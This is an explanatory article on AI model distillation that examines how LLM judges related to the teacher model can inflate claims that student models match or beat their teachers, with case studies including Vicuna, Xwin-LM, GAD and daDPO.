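# Claims that distilled models outperform their teachers when related models do the grading

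## How students learn from teachers and how model judges grade them

Distillation trains one artificial intelligence model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Students are usually smaller and cheaper to run, so developers expect them to keep most but not all of the teacher's ability. Sometimes, though, developers report that a student has equalled or overtaken its teacher. Many of those reports rely on a model judge, another language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. The judge is often the teacher itself or a closely related model. In that case, a high score may mean that the student has become more capable, or only that its answers have come to resemble text the judge scores highly.

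In 2026, governments disputed how much ability distillation passes on. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, asserted in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation from American models forms the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected this, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that such copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he also wrote that they appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims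 China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

### Training on probabilities and training on text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before picking one. A developer who has both models can train the student on the whole list of probabilities. Google researchers developed this form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In an example from *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright 2026), a teacher classifying a picture assigns a probability of 85% to a motorcycle, 12% to an e-bike and 2.7% to a donkey. From the label "motorcycle" alone, the student would learn only what the object is. From the percentages, which engineers call soft labels, it also learns that e-bikes look a good deal like motorcycles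 and donkeys do not.

Training then shrinks the distance between the two lists. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two lists match and grows large when q(v) is close to zero for a token with a high p(v). Developers can also swap p and q, which penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, covers both versions. It also explains that the student can train on completions the teacher writes, or write its own for both models to score. With the second method, the teacher's probabilities apply to mistakes the student actually makes.

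Distillation from text alone discards the percentages, so the student receives only the token that the teacher picked. Training raises the student's probability for that token. In Wright's example, the student would get the word "motorcycle" and nothing about e-bikes. A developer could recover part of the lost information by asking the teacher the same question many times and counting the different answers, but the teacher would have to generate many more answers.

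A student of a closed commercial model has little more than text to learn from. The model's application programming interface (API) returns the answer and at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, while the company keeps the full probabilities and the model's weights private. A student trained only on text from such a teacher is called an imitation model. Providers may also withhold the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their terms of service generally forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing language models, though providers have seldom enforced this, according to *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

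Some methods get more out of a teacher's text than plain copying does. In *Distillation without the dark*, the infrastructure company Baseten replicated one such method from Microsoft Research, with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 as teacher and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as student. A third model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student earns more reward as its answers become harder to distinguish from the teacher's. The student is therefore rewarded for resembling the teacher, which favors correct answers to the extent that the teacher's answers are correct and the discriminator detects this.

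The meaning of "distillation" has broadened over the years. Google released BERT, a large language model, in 2018, and a year later other developers distilled it into the smaller DistilBERT, according to Quanta Magazine's history of the technique. That use is close to the original sense, but people now apply the word to almost any training on a stronger model's outputs, including training on data mass-produced with a teacher. Toner told the senators that distillation works only as one part of a larger training pipeline and cannot be used to steal a model wholesale, and that public information does not show how much it has contributed to Chinese progress. The rest of the pipeline matters when a student is said to have overtaken its teacher, because the student has its own pretraining and its developers may add other data and further training. Its lead may come from those sources rather than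 from the teacher.

### One pipeline, from prompts to a win rate

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a typical pipeline in *Preference Leakage*. They drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had three teachers answer every one: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned (continued training) two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each teacher's answers. They started from the raw pretrained versions because the ready-made chat versions might already have been trained on text from other teachers.

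The test used two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and its designers revised the first version's scoring to reduce the effect of answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions in English, and its results correlate at 96.7% with human votes on hard prompts. Two students answer each question, and a judge picks the better answer. A student's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge prefers its answer.

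Li and colleagues matched students against each other because they wanted to compare judges. To test whether a student beats its teacher, an evaluator would compare the student's answers directly with the teacher's, or compare both models with a third model, called the reference opponent, and this choice matters more than it seems to.

### How judges grade, and why developers adopted them

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the standard account of model judges, describes three grading formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then picks one or declares a tie. This catches small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The order of the answers can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept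 its verdict in only 65% of cases. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, typically out of ten. This takes less compute when there are many models to grade, but it can miss small differences between two models, and the scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

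Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution, called a reference answer, to the judge's prompt. This is different from a reference opponent, which is a rival model. Zheng and colleagues tried the method on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on a basic problem that it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each question first and added its solution to the prompt, failures fell to 3 of 20.

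Developers turned to model judges because the alternatives were poor. Human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of quality for open-ended requests such as writing a travel blog post. Multiple-choice tests gave chat-tuned models similar scores to the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the tuned ones.

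Zheng and colleagues built two benchmarks to compare model judges with people. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply; it collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, the team recruited 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. When GPT-4 and a human rater both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that model judges agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

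The figure is sound for what it measures, but it gives limited support to claims about a student and its teacher. It leaves out ties and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers, which together made up about a third of the votes. With those included, GPT-4 and the humans agreed 66% of the time, compared with 63% between humans and 33% by chance. Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Some pairs were lopsided because the six models included a raw LLaMA-13B that lost to almost everything. A claim that a student matches its teacher concerns a closely matched pair, for which agreement is nearer 70%, with 50% expected by chance.

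The direction of a judge's disagreements with human raters also matters. Suppose the raters split evenly between a student and its teacher, and the judge agrees with them on 85% of the questions. If the judge favors the student on all of the other 15%, the student's win rate will be 65%. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a judge that systematically favors one side could produce this result and still pass the agreement test.

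### Four meanings of "beats the teacher"

A student may outperform its teacher by getting a higher average score when a judge marks each model's answers separately. It may have a higher win rate against a reference opponent, in which case the student's answers are never compared directly with the teacher's. It may win head to head, with the judge preferring its answers to the teacher's on most prompts. Or it may be more accurate on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, where the mark doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

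These can diverge even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In an invented test of ten prompts, one judge scores each answer from a teacher, a student and a reference opponent out of ten, and always picks the answer it scores higher.

| Prompts | Teacher | Student | Reference opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts, each | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 prompts, each | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 prompts, each | 6 | 5 | 9 |
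| Average score | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The student beats the reference opponent on seven of ten prompts and the teacher beats it on five, so a leaderboard would show 70% for the student and 50% for the teacher. But the teacher has the higher average score, and it wins eight of the ten prompts when compared directly with the student. The student does better on the leaderboard because win rates ignore margins. Its seven one-point wins over the reference opponent each count as much as one of the teacher's three-point wins.

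In a milder case from real data, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 was significantly better than GPT-3.5 in direct comparison in the mathematics category of MT-Bench, even though the two had similar average win rates against the other models (66.1% and 63.8%). Both had failed some of the hard questions.

Accuracy on checkable tasks can diverge from all the judged measures. Stanford researchers made the student model Alpaca-13B by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on 52,000 samples from an OpenAI model. The fine-tuning raised the model's MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, from 2.61 to 4.53 out of ten. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose only from 47.0 to 48.1. Both results can be right, because a model can get better at following instructions without learning much more, but the judged score alone would suggest a much larger improvement.

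### How a judge can be related to a teacher

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model that writes the training data (the teacher) can be related to the model that grades the student (the judge). They can be the same model, as when GPT-4o writes the answers on which the student trains and then grades the student. One can inherit from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other's weights or because it trained on the other's outputs, and the judge can be either the earlier or the later model. Or they can belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, which usually share a design and much of their pretraining data. In an early case, the Vicuna Team (2023) trained a chatbot, Vicuna, on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and GPT-4 then graded it.

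A teacher and judge can be related without anyone intending it, because developers want the best available model both to write their training data and to grade the outcome. For long stretches, that has been the same model, or two from the same company.

Choosing a judge from a different company rules out identity and family membership, but it may not rule out inheritance. Most developers do not disclose their training data. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied heavily on Chinese open-weight models for their training, and Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, answered "Partly." Some lineages are hard to classify even with full disclosure. A developer might use a GPT model to write a first batch of data, train a small specialised model on that batch, have the small model process millions of documents, and train a new model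 on the results. Interconnects raises this case and leaves open whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT, which an evaluator would have to decide before choosing an unrelated judge.

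## Published claims that a student matched or beat its teacher

Some developers claim parity, that a student is about as good as its teacher, and others claim superiority. A parity claim depends on whether the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference, because otherwise the two models would look equal even if they weren't. A superiority claim needs a lead too large to be luck, and a grader that does not score the student higher for reasons other than quality.

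In March 2023, the Vicuna Team claimed that its chatbot had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In September 2023, Xwin-LM's developers announced that their model was the first to surpass GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark. *PLaD* (2024), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Google, reports that a student half its teacher's size slightly outperformed the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a student with 14 billion parameters as comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. *daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with a fifth of its parameters removed nearly matched its teacher, and that a student about a fifth of its teacher's size occasionally outperformed the teacher.

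| Claim | Student | Teacher | Judge | Judge's relation to teacher | Measure | Student v teacher | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity, the Vicuna Team | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Same family | Total points on 80 questions | 638 v 693 | None at launch |
| Parity, Chi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-4o | Same family | Score against GPT-4o's own answers, 500 prompts | 52.1 v 51.7 | Human raters, but no comparison with the teacher |
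| Near parity, Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B with 20% of parameters removed | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o | Inheritance: Vicuna trained on ChatGPT's answers | Wins minus losses, 300 prompts | −7.3% | None |
| Superiority, Xwin-LM | Xwin-LM-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Same model | Win rate against an older model; win rate head to head | 95.57% v 95.28%; 60.61% | None that includes GPT-4 |
| Superiority, *PLaD* | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Small reward model | None known | Win rate against human-written replies | 27.74% v 26.95% | GPT-3.5, but no matching score for the teacher |
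| Superiority, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | None known | Wins minus losses, 300 prompts | +14.0% | Knowledge and mathematics tests, with the student far behind |

### Ninety per cent of ChatGPT

Vicuna's percentage is the ratio of its total score to ChatGPT's. The Vicuna Team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, mathematics and Fermi problems (rough numerical estimates). For each question, GPT-4 read two chatbots' answers in a single prompt and gave each a score out of ten based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, which gives 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the rest.

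Reporting one model's score as a percentage of another's makes the two look closer than they are, because even a poor answer earns several points. In the same test, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Stanford's Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions, yet Alpaca scored 583 points to Vicuna's 704, or 83% of Vicuna's total. A model that scores 83% therefore loses almost every comparison, while one that scores 92% loses somewhat more often than it wins.

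Vicuna's score also depended on which model it was compared with. GPT-4 gave the same Vicuna answers 704 points when they were paired with Alpaca's, 694 with the raw LLaMA's, 655.5 with those of Google's Bard and 638 with ChatGPT's. That 66-point range is wider than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 was scoring the answers relative to each other more than on a fixed scale, so the totals are little evidence of how good Vicuna was in absolute terms.

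The Vicuna Team was open about much of this. An asterisk on the 90% in the launch post's title leads to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the post warns that GPT-4 is not very good at judging code and mathematics. The post also describes Vicuna's quality as on par with ChatGPT's, which the team's numbers do not support. They support the more modest claim that GPT-4 often found little to fault in Vicuna's answers when comparing them with ChatGPT's, which is still striking for a model that cost about $300 to train.

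### A lead of two questions over GPT-4

The Xwin-LM developers added no such caveat. Their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was built on Meta's open Llama 2. At the time, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Xwin-LM won 95.57% of the comparisons and GPT-4's own answers won 95.28%, a difference of about two questions. Each model lost fewer than 40 comparisons, so the benchmark left almost no room to show a difference between them.

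The head-to-head result, 60.61% against GPT-4, is a much larger lead, but GPT-4 also lost to other models in the same table. Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat beat it on 51.19% of the questions and Xwin-LM's 13-billion-parameter version on 55.30%, although both had done worse than GPT-4 against text-davinci-003. In October the developers released new versions of the two smaller models. Xwin-LM (2023) reports win rates against GPT-4 of 59.83% for the new 7-billion-parameter model and 70.36% for the 13-billion one, up from 47.57% and 55.30% a month earlier.

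The model card's own results give reason to doubt that these win rates show a fairly small open model overtaking GPT-4 in general ability by a wide margin within weeks. The September 13-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003 on 91.76% of AlpacaEval's questions, but averaged 61.9 on four academic tests, compared with 70.9 for text-davinci-003. A high win rate under this judge therefore doesn't guarantee better academic scores. The card gives no academic scores for GPT-4, so readers cannot make the same check on the headline claim.

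Two examples on the card show what could count as a win. GPT-4 gets the apple's location wrong in a puzzle about an apple under a plate, and Xwin-LM gets it right. In the other example, a user asks how to say "good evening" in French. GPT-4 answers in one sentence, while Xwin-LM adds when to use the phrase, where it comes from and how to pronounce it. Xwin-LM's answer to the puzzle is clearly better, but whether its French answer is better depends on whether the user wanted the extra detail.

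What did the 2023 model train on? The card credits reinforcement learning from human feedback but names no dataset. Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Xwin-LM*, later described a pipeline in which GPT-4 supplied most of the guidance:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 6,206 conversations in which GPT-4 had written the replies.
2. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers, and GPT-4 chose the better one in each of about 240,000 pairs. From these choices they trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
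3. The model wrote 64 answers to each of about 96,000 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the answers with the highest scores.
4. They finished with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

GPT-4 then graded the finished model, so the judge was also the teacher that had written answers and supplied preferences for training. Ni and colleagues describe using one model throughout as a way to make the pipeline transferable.

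The 2023 release probably used the same kind of data, though the exact data behind the 95.57% are unconfirmed. Ni and colleagues write that their model held first place on AlpacaEval from September to November 2023, and the European Open Source AI Index, which tracks what developers disclose, cites their paper for the data behind the October version. However, the developers trained the October models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, while Ni and colleagues chose DPO, partly because they had found PPO hard to run on larger models.

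Ni and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 16,000 conversational turns from GPT-4 beat one fine-tuned on 19,000 turns from GPT-3.5 by 9.63 percentage points on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. They suggested that GPT-4's answers may be better training material, or that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its own outputs, but their experiment could not separate the two explanations. AlpacaEval's leaderboard carried a similar caution about the judge's possible bias, along with one that GPT-4 may favour longer answers.

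The 60.61% may understate Xwin-LM's lead over GPT-4, because GPT-4 was comparing the student's answers with its own, and any self-preference would count against the student. But GPT-4 could also favour a student trained on its verdicts, which would inflate the lead. Without another judge, nobody can tell which bias was larger.

Ni and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter model before and after the later training stages, first on its ordinary answers and then on the best of 64 attempts, which the reward model picked. Ordinary answers improved by 7.41 points on AlpacaEval, and the best attempts by only 1.05. The training had mostly made the model produce its good answers more reliably. This helps users, but it is weak evidence that the student's underlying ability had risen to GPT-4's level.

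### GPT-5-Chat and its 14-billion-parameter student

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) is the Microsoft method that Baseten later replicated, in which a discriminator's score serves as the student's reward. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The student first copied those answers for one pass through the data. Two adversarial passes followed, in which the discriminator D gave every answer a score and trained to minimise

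−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's.

This objective has a natural stopping point. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator would learn:

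D(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + c(x)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities of giving answer y to prompt x, and c depends only on the prompt. Once the student gives every answer as often as the teacher does, the fraction equals one and all answers to a prompt receive the same score, so the objective does not push the student beyond its teacher.

A student could still really outperform its teacher. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues found that GAD concentrates on the kinds of answer the student can produce, rather than covering everything the teacher might produce. A student that reproduced the teacher's typical good answers and skipped its occasional bad ones would give better answers on average. It could also keep strengths from its own earlier training. But the student's lead could equally come from how Chi and colleagues measured it.

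They tested five students on four sets of prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o first wrote a reference answer and then marked that answer and the tested model's answer from 1 to 10. In the resulting score, 50 means parity with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore the judge and the reference opponent at once, and it belongs to the teacher's family. It never compared a student's answer directly with GPT-5-Chat's. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter student, with the average length of the answers in tokens:

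| Test set | GPT-5-Chat | Student before distillation | Student after copying only | Student after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, 500 prompts | 51.7 (329) | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Dolly, 500 prompts | 49.8 (149) | 49.1 (202) | 48.2 (151) | 50.4 (263) |
| SelfInst, 252 prompts | 49.7 (189) | 49.4 (252) | 49.4 (200) | 51.1 (284) |
| Vicuna, 80 prompts | 49.9 (379) | 50.0 (475) | 49.7 (403) | 51.6 (500) |

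The 14-billion-parameter GAD student scores above its teacher on all four test sets. Chi and colleagues claimed only that the student was comparable to GPT-5-Chat on the LMSYS-Chat prompts and, in their conclusion, that it rivalled the teacher. Across all five students, GAD models outscore the teacher in 7 of 20 combinations of student and test set. Besides the 14-billion-parameter model's four, two of these belong to the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and one to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Neither of the two 3-billion-parameter students outscores the teacher on any set.

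The student's scores before distillation are the best guide to what these leads mean. On the Vicuna questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before it had seen any answers from GPT-5-Chat, which scored 49.9. On SelfInst the two were 0.3 points apart. Because the student already roughly matched the teacher on these two tests, they cannot show that distillation brought it level. GPT-4o also rated GPT-5-Chat's answers slightly below its own on three of the four sets. The newer model may have been no better on these prompts, or GPT-4o's scores may not have reflected the difference.

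The headline claim rests on the LMSYS-Chat prompts, which separate models better. Before distillation, the five students scored between 44.0 and 50.0 on them, all below the teacher's 51.7. The 14-billion-parameter student did improve enough to pass the teacher, but its final lead is 0.4 points, and Chi and colleagues published no margin of error. They had also chosen which saved version of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score.

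Length also complicates the comparison. The GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's on LMSYS-Chat and three quarters longer on Dolly, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when grading. The student that had only copied the teacher wrote answers about as long as the teacher's on most sets and scored below the teacher on all four.

Chi and colleagues also had human raters compare three GAD students with their undistilled versions and with students trained by plain copying. In almost all comparisons, the GAD student won more than half the time and lost less than 30%. This is good evidence, independent of GPT-4o, that the method improves a student. But the raters never saw GPT-5-Chat's answers next to the student's, so the only evidence that the student matches its teacher comes from GPT-4o's grading.

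A second experiment shows that a student can also slightly outscore its teacher on this measure when the judge has no obvious tie to the teacher, especially where the teacher's own score is low. Chi and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher of the two Llama students and kept GPT-4o as the judge. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 49.9 to the teacher's 49.1 on Dolly and 50.5 to 49.4 on SelfInst, but scored slightly below the teacher on the other two sets. The smaller student scored below it on all four. The 8-billion-parameter student also scored higher on Dolly and SelfInst after learning from Qwen than from GPT-5-Chat.

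### Students ahead under unrelated graders

The leads in *PLaD* and *daDPO* also came from graders with no known relation to the teacher, which removes one source of doubt.

*PLaD* assumes that the teacher's answer to any prompt is better than the student's because the teacher is larger. The researchers paired the two models' answers and trained the student to give the teacher's answer the higher probability. They then measured how often a small reward model, trained largely on human preferences, scored each model's output above a text written by a person. On data like those in the case where the student won, the reward model correctly predicted which of two replies people preferred about 69% of the time.

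On a dialogue task that used prompts from Anthropic's collection of human preferences, the LLaMA-2 student had a win rate of 27.74% against human-written replies, compared with 26.95% for its teacher. With roughly 6,600 test prompts, a gap of 0.79 points is about one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so it could easily be luck. The teacher was also weak, losing almost three quarters of its comparisons and scoring only 1.3 points higher than the student did before distillation.

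The student scored below its teacher in the other three main comparisons. The gap was smallest for a pair of older GPT-Neo models that summarised Reddit posts, where the student scored 14.76% and the teacher 15.35%. On the same task, the LLaMA-2 student scored 40.46% and its teacher 45.28%. The researchers repeated some of the grading with GPT-3.5, which confirmed that their method improved the student over its starting point and over rival methods. They give no GPT-3.5 score for the teacher against the human-written texts, so this check does not cover the claim that a student matched or beat its teacher. They list the assumption that the teacher is better as a limitation, since it may stop holding for a carefully trained student.

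Zhang and colleagues obtained a larger lead. They had the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters answer 49,839 user prompts. Their version of DPO trains the student to favour the teacher's answers and also uses the teacher's probabilities. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to 300 new prompts from the same source. The student's wins minus its losses came to 14.0% of all prompts, which the paper calls a win rate. Without ties, that would mean winning 57% of the comparisons. Chance would typically move the 14.0% figure by less than six points, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead.

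Other tests of the same student give a different picture:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head with the teacher (wins minus losses) | −61.7% | +14.0% | – |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 65.50% | 81.49% | 93.08% |
| MT-Bench, out of ten | 5.28 | 6.10 | 7.42 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 60.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 53.1 | 52.4 | 82.4 |

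On prompts that resembled its training data, the student went from losing heavily to winning. It closed a little over half of the gap to the teacher on AlpacaEval and less than two fifths on MT-Bench. Its knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ranking of answers may have contained useful signals the teacher had never encountered. If so, the benefit was narrow. A simpler explanation is that the student learned to write the kind of reply GPT-4o prefers on everyday user prompts, and that this mattered more on such prompts than the teacher's greater knowledge.

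The claim that the pruned Vicuna-7B nearly matched the original rests on a comparison in which, after training, it trailed by only 7.3 points in wins minus losses. On AlpacaEval, it scored 54.04%, compared with 65.71% for the original.

These two papers show that a related judge cannot fully explain why some students appear to beat their teachers. A small lead can be due to chance, and a larger one can appear on one kind of prompt but not on another.

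### Claims from 2026

The main claimed result of three 2026 papers that used OpenAI's GPT-5 models as teachers is an improvement over other distillation methods rather than over the teacher.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced GAD's discriminator with a simpler step. They recorded the student's answers once, before training, and used DPO to train the student to favour GPT-5-Chat's answers over those. They tested four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with GPT-4o scoring the answers. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and it trained ten times faster.

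Chen and colleagues' method assumes that a small student's untrained answers are almost always worse than the teacher's. But Chi and colleagues, who used the same teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and a student from the same Qwen2.5 family, found that the untrained student scored level with the teacher on the Vicuna questions. Either GPT-4o scores on those questions fail to reflect a real gap in quality, in which case parity on them means very little, or the assumption is wrong for the larger students. The success of Chen and colleagues' training doesn't show which explanation is right, because they also measured it with GPT-4o scores.

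Ma and colleagues, at Meta, tested GAD-type training with judges from outside OpenAI: two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. They trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the GPT-5-Chat answers that the GAD researchers had released. The students improved on their undistilled versions by 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points, and the team's modified training beat standard GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points. This makes it less likely that the gains from GAD-type training are peculiar to OpenAI's judges, although the Qwen judges are related to the Qwen student. Like the human ratings in the original GAD paper, these comparisons show improvement over a starting point, but not that the student has reached its teacher.

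*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses tasks with checkable answers, including competition mathematics, and has GPT-5.2 teach the small open model Qwen3-4B through text alone. In a parallel experiment with the open Qwen3-30B-A3B as teacher, the teacher averaged 56.46% on four sets of competition problems and the untrained student 15.63%, a gap of about 41 points. On chat prompts scored by GPT-4o, a student and a teacher can be a fraction of a point apart before training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's average on the competition problems to 17.29%. Two methods that use the teacher's probabilities produced large gains, raising it to 32.82% and 35.25%, but the better result was still about 21 points below the teacher's.

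### How often students catch up

No systematic count of these claims appears to exist. The closest is an informal survey in the appendix of the preference-leakage paper by Li and colleagues. They found students of GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, listed on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all of which used GPT-4 as the judge. They also cite six studies that used the same model, or related ones, both to produce training data and to evaluate the results. From this they conclude that the problem is widespread.

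The survey shows that related judges are easy to find, but not how common they are, because Li and colleagues do not say how many studies they examined to find the six. It also does not show how often students beat their teachers, since a study can use a related judge and report that the student lost.

Counts within single papers are a little more informative because they include the losses. GAD students led GPT-5-Chat in 7 of 20 cases and the Qwen teacher in 2 of 8. The *PLaD* student led in one of four main comparisons. In *daDPO*, Zhang and colleagues trained five students with their full method. One beat its teacher in direct comparison, but none did on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. In all these papers, students fell short of their teachers more often than they passed them. Readers who see only the abstracts would get a different impression, since the *daDPO* abstract mentions the student that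 won and the pruned model that came close, but not the three that stayed far behind.

Pooling these counts would still not show how often students match or beat their teachers. Researchers are more likely to write up and promote a method that worked, and each paper includes several comparisons in which a student could score higher. Suppose 100 teams each train a student slightly worse than its teacher and test it on four sets of prompts. If each student has a 10% chance of outscoring its teacher by luck on any one set, independently of the others, about 34 teams will have at least one win to report, even though every student is worse than its teacher.

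Some of the reports also share training data or test questions. Ma and colleagues trained on GPT-5-Chat answers from the GAD project, and one of GAD's four test sets consists of the 80 questions from Vicuna's launch. Several papers with similar results may therefore rely on the same teacher's answers or the same weak test, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of separate experiments.

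Finally, much distillation is not publicly disclosed. Li and colleagues note that few student-teacher pairs are publicly documented and that most leaderboards lack the information needed to identify them. A developer that does not disclose its training data will not report whether its model beat its teacher. Measuring how often students match or beat their teachers would require a list of distillation runs, including failures, compiled before anyone knew the results.

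## What imitation training transfers: the 2023 Berkeley experiment and its successors

A student model that does well on chat prompts may have learned its teacher's knowledge and methods, or only its writing style. In May 2023, two months after Vicuna launched with a claim of 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained its own imitation models to find out which. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) concluded that such models learn "style, not content".

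### Broad and narrow imitation

The team used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion as base models. For broad imitation, which means trying to copy ChatGPT across everything it does, they gathered already published text: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (which also supplied Vicuna's training data), 27,000 answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger base model.

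Narrow imitation copies the teacher on one task. The team chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about Wikipedia topics. They showed ChatGPT a few sample questions with answers and had it write 6,000 more.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they could rate the two as equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 also graded the same comparison. The team also ran three standard benchmarks: Natural Questions, MMLU for academic knowledge and HumanEval for programming.

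### What the raters and the benchmarks found

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, it is closer to a claim that the models are equal than a claim that the student is better. Two evenly matched models would each reach 70% if raters called 40% of the pairs equal.

The benchmarks gave a different result. The conference version of the paper, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), adds a summarisation test, scored by how many words a summary shares with a reference summary:

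| Training data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | Summaries, 7B | Summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw LLaMA) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

After broad imitation training, the 13-billion-parameter model answered fewer factual questions correctly than before. Its scores on academic knowledge, programming and school mathematics (added in the conference version) did not improve either. Adding more imitation data did not help, but moving to a larger base model raised every score. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that their imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth as much text. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base would require a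 dataset much closer in size to the pretraining data.

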